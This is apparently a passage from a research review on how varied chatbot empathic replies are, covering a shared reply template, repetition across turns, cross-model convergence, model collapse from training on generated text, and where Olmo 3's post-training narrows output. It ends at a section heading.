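| Paraphrasing | Restates what the person told them | "You trained her, and now she has the job you wanted." | P |
| Empowerment | Praises the person's strength or ability | "You're very good at this work." | E |
| Reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation | "There will be other openings." | R |
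| Advice | Suggests something to do | "Ask your manager what tipped it." | A |
| Information | Gives a fact or a resource | "Many companies give feedback to internal candidates." | I |
| Questioning | Asks about the situation or feeling | "How did you find out?" | none |
| Self-disclosure | Shares an experience of their own | "Same thing happened to me at my last job." | none |
| Assistance | Offers to help in person | "I'm coming over with food." | none |

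The raters labelled phrases, so one sentence could hold several tactics, and they counted consecutive uses of the same tactic as one. They agreed well on which tactics a sentence contained, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less on the order. Turning one rater's sequence into another's took an average of 3.7 insertions, deletions or substitutions, for sequences about 10.6 tactics long.

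In Study 1, 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts. They were told to write as a close friend would and to give the best empathic response they could, at any length. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered the same posts, producing 303 replies.

Study 2 was larger and less controlled. The researchers took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words on each of 1,000 Reddit posts and compared these comments with 2,962 replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. This time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the text. When the researchers tested it on the Study 1 replies, its labels matched the human ones only moderately, with an average F1 of 0.70. (F1 penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and 1 is perfect.) It identified advice well (0.84) but reappraisal poorly (0.45).

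Another 500 people rated the Study 1 replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71 and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20, perhaps because the models' replies so reliably began by showing an understanding of the message.

In Study 1, the average human reply contained 5.5 different tactics, and the averages for the three models were similar, from 5.1 to 5.5. But the models used the same few tactics nearly every time. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in all of its replies, gave advice in 96 percent, information in 94 percent and validation in 90 percent. It asked a question in about 6 percent, and it never offered help or described an experience of its own. The freelancers who wrote the human replies also paraphrased and advised in roughly nine out of ten, but they used the other tactics more often. For example, 17 percent of their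 replies contained self-disclosure.

### How the template works

If each tactic is a letter, a reply becomes a string such as XPVPA. The researchers searched the Study 1 replies for a regular expression, a formula that matches strings, which would fit as many replies as possible and account for as much of each reply as possible. They built it up in five stages, and the longest version is

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

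Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more in a row", and a question mark means "optional". To fit the template, a reply must open with paraphrasing or validation, possibly after a word of sympathy. It then gives advice, information or more paraphrasing, and after that alternates between warm and practical passages. A reply that ends partway through the template also fits if it has reached the first practical passage.

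One of GPT-4 Turbo's replies went to a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It fits the template like this:

| Part of the template | Matching part of the reply |
|---|---|
| `X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | A paraphrase of the rage and frustration, then a remark that passion for a hobby is understandable |
| `[XE]?` | An expression of concern |
| `[AIP]+` | A paraphrase of the extreme reactions and the self-harm |
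| `[VXER]+` | Approval of the person for recognising the problem |
| `[AIP]+` | Advice on time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity and self-talk, mostly with reasons |
| `[VXER]+` | A reminder that it's only a game and that everyone has bad luck |
| `[AIP]+` | Advice to confide in someone and to consider therapy, with reasons |

The reply continues for a few sentences after the template ends, so the template covers 80.8 percent of the reply's tactics. The next table gives the results for all the writers.

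| Writer | Replies that fit (%) | Share of a fitting reply that the template covers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: paid writers | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

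The researchers built the template from the Study 1 replies, so it was partly guaranteed to fit them well. Study 2 is the fairer test because it used new posts and newer models, and the template still fitted between 60 and 83 percent of model replies.

The template is much less rigid than a script. The sets AIP and VXER together contain all seven lettered tactics, so these can follow the opening in any order. A reply fails to fit only if it opens differently, or if a question, an offer of help or a personal story appears before the pattern is complete. Most chatbot replies therefore share a standard opening and lack the same three tactics.

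The low figure for Reddit shows that commenters don't write like the chatbots, but they may well have a template of their own. On a relationship forum, for example, commenters could just as routinely describe their own divorce and then give blunt advice, and this pattern wouldn't detect that.

### Other explanations for the gap

Length explains little of the difference between the models' replies and people's. Only the models were asked to keep to a word limit, of 100 to 150 words, and a tight limit could push any writer towards a standard form. But GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit so often that its replies averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers'. Even so, 83 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies fitted the template. In Study 2, GPT-4o's replies averaged 179 words and the Reddit commenters' averaged 183.

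Self-disclosure explains more of the gap between chatbots and people, but a large gap remains even after the most generous allowance for it. Developers may have chosen honesty over invented personal stories, and replies without such stories are more likely to fit the template. On Reddit, 68.2 percent of the comments contained self-disclosure, and 6.4 percent of all comments fitted the template. If all of those that fitted came from the 31.8 percent without self-disclosure, the share of that group fitting the template would be 6.4/31.8, or 20 percent at most. The models in Study 2 reached 60 to 83 percent. The same calculation for the freelancers gives at most 49 percent, compared with 83 to 90 percent for the models in Study 1.

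The gap depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. It is 43 to 50 percentage points with the freelancers and 53 to 76 with the Reddit commenters. The two groups of people also differed from each other. The correlation between their rates of using each tactic was only 0.37, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 between old and new versions of the same model. The freelancers had studied psychology and were answering a request for empathy, while Reddit commenters write for many reasons and get upvotes for wit and bluntness as well as kindness. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that a few freelancers may have used a chatbot, which would make the people in Study 1 look more like the models than they are.

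The freelancers are the better comparison of the two groups because their task was closer to the models'. In Study 1, the rank correlation between how often people used each tactic and how often a model did was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models favoured the same tactics as people, but almost always used the common ones and almost never used the rare ones. Training seems to have exaggerated an existing human habit.

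### Repetition from one turn to the next

A friend who opens with validation and advice may do something quite different in the next message. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, tested whether chatbots do so as well. They used the same ten tactics and a measure they call stickiness:

P(T ∈ turn t | T ∈ turn t − 1).

Stickiness is the probability that a tactic used in one supporter turn appears again in the next. If a supporter validates and advises in one turn, then validates and asks a question in the next, one of the two original tactics is repeated, so stickiness for that pair of turns is 0.5.

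The chatbot turns came from 322 conversations in which real users had turned to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 for emotional support.

| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Overlap in two-word phrases | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

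BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, compares texts using vectors for their words. It shows no sign that the chatbots repeat themselves more than people do, although the chatbots' stickiness is about twice that of people. Raw BERTScores are close to the top of the scale for almost any two English sentences, so this measure was unlikely to reveal much.

The human figure is the weak point of the comparison. It comes from 50 conversations in a pilot dataset that Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Zhan and colleagues describe these as conversations between humans, but Kumar and colleagues list only the supporter as human. In the full experiment that followed, reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants practised on an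 AI that played a person in trouble. The human baseline therefore probably comes from paid participants consoling an AI about an assigned topic, while the chatbots were answering real users.

Length is a more serious problem, because longer turns have room for more tactics, and the more tactics a turn contains, the more of them will recur by chance. The human turns averaged 20.6 words and about two tactics. A supporter who picked two of the ten tactics at random each turn would have a stickiness of 0.20, and one who picked five would have 0.50. In a later test by Zhan and colleagues, two small Qwen3 models given a simple instruction to be empathic used about four and a half tactics per turn. Their stickiness was 0.51 and 0.57, not far above the 0.45 or so that random choice would produce. If GPT-4 and the others used as many tactics per turn, a large part of the doubling comes from using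 more tactics.

Another result suggests that chance isn't the only explanation. If a chatbot used a tactic in one turn, it was much more likely to use it in the next, whereas human supporters were only slightly more likely to repeat one. Longer turns alone wouldn't create that difference, although a mix of conversations with long turns and conversations with short ones could contribute to it.

The reason for the repetition may not matter much to users. Users rated the chatbot after 69 of the conversations, and those whose chatbot had higher stickiness were somewhat less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). That was the only one of eight such correlations that was statistically significant, so it's a hint at most. Zhan and colleagues later developed MINT, a training method that rewards a model for changing tactics between turns.

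### Strategy balance in short replies

*HEART* avoids the problem of length by asking both people and models for messages of one to three sentences. The benchmark consists of 300 unfinished support conversations based on ESConv. For each one, 16 models and three people from a pool of twelve each wrote the next supporter message. A classifier then marked which of 15 strategies each message contained. It agreed well with human labels on a sample of 300 messages (F1 of 0.86).

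The researchers calculated how often each group used each of 15 strategies, then took the standard deviation of those percentages. Equal use of every strategy would give zero. The standard deviation was 16.3 percentage points for people and about 21 to 23 for the GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude families. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 points for people and 71 to 80 points for the models. People also favoured some strategies over others, but the models' replies were more concentrated on a few, mainly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

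The difference may be partly due to the instructions, since the models were told to acknowledge feelings, while the people were asked to use a natural, speech-like tone. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second on the benchmark, but that model isn't in any of the four families compared here.

In 20 of the conversations, the researchers had used a model to make the seeker angry or sceptical. In these cases, people named the tension or set a boundary more often than the models did, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. With so few conversations the finding is exploratory, but it suggests that a narrow range of styles could serve such users poorly, since someone who has just rejected reassurance is unlikely to want more of it.

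### Signs of a wider range

*Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared replies to verbal harassment from GPT-4o, mental health professionals and people without mental health training, and found that the model suggested more diverse and more active ways of coping. This finding is compatible with a shared template, despite the apparent contradiction, because chatbots can suggest many ways of coping and still give advice in nearly every reply. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's reply about the video game recommended time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk, a confidant and a therapist, all of which count as advice.

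The template also isn't fixed. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that the mix of supportive behaviour changed when a model took the role of a friend or a therapist, and also depended on whether the user was venting or asking for advice. When users were venting, replies contained more soothing and more endorsement of the user, and the difference in endorsement between the friend and the therapist was larger. Gueorguieva and colleagues used one plain prompt and no memory of earlier chats, and describe their template as a starting point that personas or memory might shift. Users who never set a persona will mostly get that starting point.

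It is unclear whether the template survives in current models. The models in the template and stickiness studies date from 2022 to 2025. *HEART* includes GPT-5, the Claude 4.5 models and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which are about a year old. Nobody appears to have published a template or stickiness test of the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is Gong and colleagues' prompting experiment, which suggests that the narrowness has lessened in newer models but not disappeared. Those models were writing fictional conversations, so the result is only a rough guide to how they answer users.

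*One Question, Four Voices* (November 2026) compared advice on caring for people with Alzheimer's disease from two chatbots, physicians and fellow caregivers. The chatbots' replies clustered near the top of the scales for emotional support, while the fellow caregivers offered sympathy in language tied to concrete experience. A judge model's confidence scores for politeness averaged 5.0 for both chatbots, 4.98 for physicians and 4.72 for caregivers. In this respect, at least, the chatbots resemble the physicians more than the caregivers do. Scores so close to the maximum can't show whether two chatbots are polite in the same way.

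### Whether different models converge

If every chatbot has the same habits, a user who dislikes one gains little by switching to another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of such convergence. The researchers collected open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers, which is 1 minus the semantic distance defined earlier. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

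A figure such as 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took answers that Jiang's team had shared with them and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same question in the same language and at a similar length.

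Some of the high similarity does not reflect shared ideas, since 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. But Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. Many other comparisons each appeared rarely, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8, so the models of 2025 and early 2026 had not become more varied on this measure.

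Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the request, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many directions the pooled answers spread in rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A better prompt can therefore make a model's most common idea less frequent without clearly adding new ones. This result is a little more encouraging than that of Gong and colleagues, who tried to widen the mix of tactics by prompting.

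Neither of these studies measured how similar people's answers are. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, did so with 390 prompts in 13 languages, each of which at least three volunteers had answered. They compared the volunteers with 23 open-weight models:

| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
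| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching models brings some variety, but less than asking another person. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which might have inflated their similarity. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in similarity between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people barely changed. They report this check only for the same-model comparison, so the smaller gap between different models and different people is less certain. That gap also reverses in Basque, where people's answers were more alike than the models'.

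These three studies cover open-ended requests, and few of the prompts involve someone in distress. The direct evidence that empathic replies converge is that one template fits most of the output of three model families from three companies. Llama's fit hardly changed between versions, but Qwen's fell from 90 percent, the best of all, to 60 percent, the worst.

Several causes could have produced the shared template, and the replies alone don't show which were involved. All six models learned from human writing, and two in five of the freelancers' replies already took this form. Because readers like it, preference tuning could then have made it nearly universal. The developers may also have trained on text from each other's models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination from synthetic data as possible reasons for convergence but leave the question open.

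Gueorguieva and colleagues take the similarity across models and versions as a sign that differences in training had little effect on the template. Qwen's drop of 30 points makes that doubtful, though the two versions also answered different posts and had their replies labelled by different people. If a change in training did make Qwen3 follow the template less, counting tactics in its replies can't show which change it was.

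## Repeated training on model-written text

Training on text from earlier models is one suspected cause of the similarity between chatbots. The best-studied way this could happen is model collapse, in which one model learns from human text, another learns from the first model's output, and uncommon forms disappear along the way. The main experiments on collapse used encyclopedia articles, stories and news summaries, and none counted supportive tactics, but the mechanism is simple enough to work through with empathic styles.

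### How a rare style drops out

Suppose that 60 percent of a large set of support chats between people follow the same template, and that in 2 percent the supporter gently teases the other person out of their gloom. A developer trains a model on these chats. If training went perfectly, the model would also tease in 2 percent of its chats. The developer then has this model write a new set of chats and trains a second model on those alone. If the new set happens to contain no teasing, the second model can't learn to tease from it.

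Two forces can remove the style, chance and preference. The numbers in the examples below are illustrations and not measurements of any real dataset.

Chance matters when samples are small. If a style has a share q of the chats, the probability that it is missing from a random sample of M chats is

(1 − q)^M.

A style found in 2 percent of chats has about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of being missing from a sample of 100. In a sample of 100,000, that chance is less than 10^-800. Only much rarer styles are still at risk in a sample that large. A style found in one in 100,000 chats would be missing about 37 percent of the time.

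A preference for the common template can reduce the share of other styles however large the training set is. Suppose the template starts with a 60 percent share, or odds of 1.5, and each generation multiplies those odds by 1.5. After five generations the odds are 1.5^6, or about 11.4, which is a share of 92 percent. If the other styles keep their proportions among themselves, teasing falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. A set of 100,000 chats would still contain about 400 examples of teasing, which a developer could find and give more weight, but a sample of 100 would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

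Several ordinary steps could produce a factor of 1.5:

- **Filters.** A quality check that passes 90 percent of template chats and 60 percent of the others multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, which is 1.5.
- **Temperature.** This setting sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities by raising the odds between any two words to the power 1/τ. If the choice of style came down to a single word, a temperature τ of 0.5 would turn odds of 1.5 into 2.25.
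- **Nucleus sampling.** The program keeps only the most probable next words, up to a combined probability of, say, 95 percent. If the common openings reach that total, an opening with a 2 percent chance never appears, however many chats the developer generates.
- **Prompts.** An instruction to validate feelings, like the one Gong and colleagues gave their counsellors, favours some styles before the model has written a word.

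### Chance on its own

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out what chance does in the absence of any preference. In their mathematical model, each generation learns the exact proportions in its sample and then produces the next sample of n items. They were studying the next word in a given context, but the arithmetic is the same for styles. Let D be the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. After m generations, its expected value is

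D_m = (1 − 1/n)^m × D_0.

With the template at 60 percent and everything else counted as one group, D starts at 0.48. Over five generations, chance reduces D to 0.46 if each sample has 100 chats and leaves it at 0.48 if each has 100,000. In this example, the preference described above lowers D to 0.15 over the same period, a larger drop than chance causes even with the smaller samples.

If the process never ends, chance eventually leaves only one form, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse. Their lower bound on the average time to total collapse is about 96,000 generations for the two groups in the example and samples of 100,000.

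They also proved that a form's probability of becoming the only survivor equals its original share, so teasing would take over completely in 2 percent of cases. The six chatbots that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested mostly followed the same template. A shared preference explains this much better than chance does, because if chance were the main force, chatbots with separate histories should drift towards different styles, including some odd ones. Shared training data could also explain the similarity.

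The sample size n in this mathematical model counts examples of a single context, so 100,000 chats spread over a thousand kinds of trouble leave only about 100 for each. In real language models, habits learned in one context carry over to others, which the mathematical model does not allow for, but chance could still remove a way of consoling people that is used only in one rare situation.

### The early experiments

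Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare forms, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures.

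They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage in the training set, and trained a fresh copy on the results. They repeated this for nine generations. They measured error by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models when they kept no original text, but performance fell only slightly when they included a random 10 percent of it in each round.

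Later generations of models produced more and more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. So the models became more predictable and also picked up errors. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Their theory is mostly about chance, but beam search built a strong preference for common forms into this experiment.

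Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned a somewhat larger model, OPT-350M, on three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. The first model in each chain was trained on human text, and each of the next five was trained only on the output of the one before. The table shows, as percentages, the share of three-word phrases that were distinct and the average distance between sentences in grammatical structure and in meaning.

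| Task | Measure | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Phrases | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Phrases | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Phrases | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
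| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Variety of wording fell sharply in all three tasks and variety of sentence structure in two, while variety of meaning barely changed. The stable meaning scores are less reassuring than they look, because every generation received the same human-written prompts, and the variety of topics in those prompts would alone keep the scores up.

Much of the loss also happened before any model was trained on another model's output. In the stories, phrase variety fell by 32 points overall, and 26 of those points were lost with the first model, which was trained only on human text. Variety in sentence structure, by contrast, fell mostly in the later rounds. The training set contained 272,600 stories, too many for chance to explain losses this large.

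On the story task, the researchers then tried discarding the 20 percent of generated stories that scored worst for grammatical acceptability. Variety fell faster, probably because such a filter also removes unusual but good sentences. Adding some unseen human stories in each round helped only slightly.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In most of these experiments, each new dataset replaced the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the earlier data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and generated a new collection of the same size after each round. Error rose steadily when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced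 the old stories with as much new text as the combined dataset contained, so the larger dataset doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also proved a result for a simple case, linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the error after one round. After n rounds, the error is

- c × n if new data replace old data;
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if new data are added.

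When each new batch is added to the earlier data, it makes up only 1/i of the total by round i, so the squared error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, error has grown by 55 percent if the data accumulate, compared with tenfold if each batch replaces the last.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in the language experiment came from models. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset, but it doesn't test whether human-written text has a distinct benefit.

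Average error is also a poor guide to rare forms, because common forms dominate the average. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation preserved the main differences, such as gender, but the models stopped producing details such as glasses. An empathic style with a 2 percent share is closer to one of those details, so it could disappear even with accumulation.

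The proof assumes that each round adds random noise, which partly cancels out, but a preference shifts the output in the same direction each time. The next table continues the earlier illustration, with each generation again multiplying the template's odds by 1.5. In the last column, each model is trained on equal amounts of the human chats and every generated set so far.

| Generation | Template's share of new chats, replacing | Template's share of new chats, adding |
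|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 73% |
| 3 | 84% | 76% |
| 4 | 88% | 77% |
| 5 | 92% | 79% |

Keeping the old chats greatly slows the narrowing but does not stop it. The share keeps rising after the fifth generation, though by less each time.

Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from a catastrophic rise in error to the disappearance of rare data. Two teams had looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, and one called it collapse while the other said collapse had been avoided. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

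Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions of model collapse are unlikely, because people don't discard existing internet data after training a model. They do expect models to lose some rare forms, which is the definition of collapse that matters for empathic styles, but they say it is unclear how many or how fast.

Their argument is about pretraining. Replacement is a more realistic assumption for fine-tuning, because a developer can fine-tune a support chatbot entirely on generated chats, as the makers of ExTES intended theirs to be used. Chance could also exclude a rare style. If the 87 seed dialogues for ExTES had been a random sample of human chats, a style with a 2 percent share would have been missing from them about 17 percent of the time. ChatGPT might still have produced that style, but it would have had no example of it to follow.

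### Editing human text

Another option is to have a model revise human text instead of writing new text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, first showed that even one round of training on generated text can harm a model. They trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of human text and Cosmopedia, a large collection written by Mixtral. The models predicted human text worse as the share of Cosmopedia increased. On film subtitles, the test text closest to conversation, perplexity was 28 after training on human text alone and 58 after training on Cosmopedia alone. Some of that gap may come from differences in subject and genre, since Cosmopedia isn't film dialogue.

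They also used Llama 3 to measure the perplexity, or unpredictability, of both kinds of text. Human passages ranged from 1 to over 100, while generated ones stayed between 0 and about 14. Selecting the generated passages most like human text did not restore the missing range, because none of them had perplexities that high.

Their remedy is to resample only the tokens in human text to which a model gives a probability of at least 0.99. Less predictable words, which are more likely to carry an individual voice, stay unchanged. For the linear case, they derive an error limit of 2c that holds for any number of editing rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion each round, but that it hardly fell in practice. However, the published theorem states the 2c limit without that condition, which it uses only for a tighter limit.

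In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the edited text scored slightly higher on most sets of tasks than models trained on the original. The experiments did not measure the models' variety of style. The nearest evidence for supportive dialogue is PsyDial, whose model-polished counsellor turns had almost as even a mix of tactics as ESConv. Without the unpolished transcripts, nobody can tell whether polishing narrowed the mix, but the mix was still wide afterwards.

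### Collapse as cultural evolution

The experiments so far show that variety falls but give little evidence about which forms disappear first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) based their predictions in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* on research into how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A small bias shared by all the learners grows over generations until it shapes the whole language. This suggests that the biases a model has before fine-tuning could also influence which forms survive, along with filters and sampling settings.

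They ran two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, through ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Every generation started from the same base model, so any change had to come from the data. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions in LLaMA-2's English output. The rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original entropy, a measure of variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent.

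Constructions that depend on the speaker's purpose and the state of the conversation disappeared first, after 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones. Rhetorical questions and clefts such as "It was Dana who got it" were among the early losses. People use forms like these to console each other. For example, the rhetorical question "Who wouldn't be upset?" validates a feeling. These losses affect tone more than tactics, because a model that no longer used rhetorical questions could still validate feelings in plainer words.

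Filtering gave a more hopeful result than in the 2023 study. Without a filter, irregular verb forms declined by 43 percent over ten generations. When the researchers kept the 70 percent of passages that scored best on answering questions, internal coherence and summarising, the decline was 15 percent. This filter also preserved the systematic link between the form of sentences and their meaning, but keeping a random 70 percent did not. It selected passages that conveyed their content, whereas the earlier filter had selected for conventional grammar.

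Filtering supportive dialogue for replies that sound empathic could favour the template, since people rate templated replies highly. Unusual styles might be protected if replies were instead selected for how well they fitted the particular person. None of these experiments tested either kind of filter.

### Languages and communities with little data

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that collapse will reach low-resource communities first, meaning those with little text online or little money for computing and data collection. Schaeffer and colleagues had calculated that, in a simple model of chance loss, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that the calculation relies on an abundance of data that many languages don't have.

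The sample of 100 chats in the first worked example would be far too small for English, but it may be realistic for recorded support conversations in a language with fewer speakers. In a sample of that size, a style used in 2 percent of chats has a 13 percent chance of being absent before a model has written anything. Preference could make this worse if the model's habits come mainly from English.

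Jarvis and colleagues also expect generated text to make up a larger share of all text in these languages. They reason that anyone can generate text cheaply, so its volume will follow population, while the volume of human text online follows wealth. Communities may feel forced to publish generated text in their own language to keep it visible in training data, which would dilute the human text they have. The forecast is plausible, but they don't measure how quickly either kind of text is produced.

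Their one experiment is a preliminary demonstration with GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 predicted English and French sentences more easily than Indonesian or Albanian ones. When the researchers added generated sentences to the pool, text in all the languages became more predictable and the differences between languages shrank, with Swedish and Polish changing most. But GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so it was bound to predict other languages less well, and the researchers tracked changes in a pool of text rather than training a series of new models. The case for greater risk therefore depends mostly on the arithmetic of small samples.

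As Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge, users normally choose the language of a conversation, so a model won't simply stop writing Albanian. But it could lose ways of speaking that are common among Albanians and rare in the data as a whole, even if its Albanian stays fluent.

### One or two rounds from a stronger teacher

Developers of supportive chatbots usually train on a stronger model's text once or perhaps twice, and seldom run anything like a ten-generation chain. If each round multiplied the template's odds by 1.5, its share would rise from 60 percent to 69 percent after one round and 77 percent after two, which is noticeable but far from collapse.

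Theory also suggests that a student model that copies a fixed teacher will not keep getting worse indefinitely. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if the model that wrote the data learned only from stable sources. Collapse comes from learning, directly or indirectly, from models with no stable source of their own.

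Even a stable student model can have a narrow style, because it starts from the teacher's mix of styles rather than the human mix. A student that faithfully copied GPT-4o's dialogues from Gong and colleagues' prompting test would be about as narrow as those dialogues after one round of training, without any collapse in the technical sense. The number of generations therefore matters less here than how narrow the teacher is and how much of its style the student adopts. Single-round fine-tuning experiments can test those two factors much more directly than long chains.

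Chatbot output on the web ends up in the training data of later teacher models, which creates a slower loop across the industry. This output adds to human text instead of replacing it, so the results on accumulating data apply. Those results predict stable average error, but they don't guarantee that an already rare style will persist.

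## Olmo 3: where in training variety is lost

Fine-tuning on a teacher's replies can narrow a model in a single round, and so can preference tuning. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to test the same model before and after each stage, but most developers publish only the finished version. The makers of Olmo 3 also published checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

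### Three lines from one base model

All 13 models were trained from the same pretrained base model, and they fall into three groups. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models are trained without fine-tuning or preference tuning.

| Line | Example replies for fine-tuning | Pairs for preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
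| Think | 2.3 million, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 200,000, with Qwen3 32B's reply marked better than Qwen3 0.6B's | Yes |
| Instruct | 2.2 million, from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | 260,000, some of the same kind, some judged by a GPT model | Yes |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | None | None | Yes, directly on the base model |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the replies to ordinary conversation in Think's fine-tuning data. According to *Olmo 3*, these make up about 90,000 examples, or 4 percent, with prompts from two collections of chat messages, WildChat and OpenAssistant. QwQ-32B wrote the answers for maths, coding and tasks with strict formatting rules. Instruct drew on more sources, but the three that Karouzos and colleagues name all come from OpenAI and may write in similar ways.

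The lines are not fully independent either. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, so Instruct began without whatever variety that model had lost. No line has a counterpart trained on human-written replies, so the study can compare mixtures of model-written text with each other but can't show whether human-written replies would have preserved more variety.

### What each stage removed

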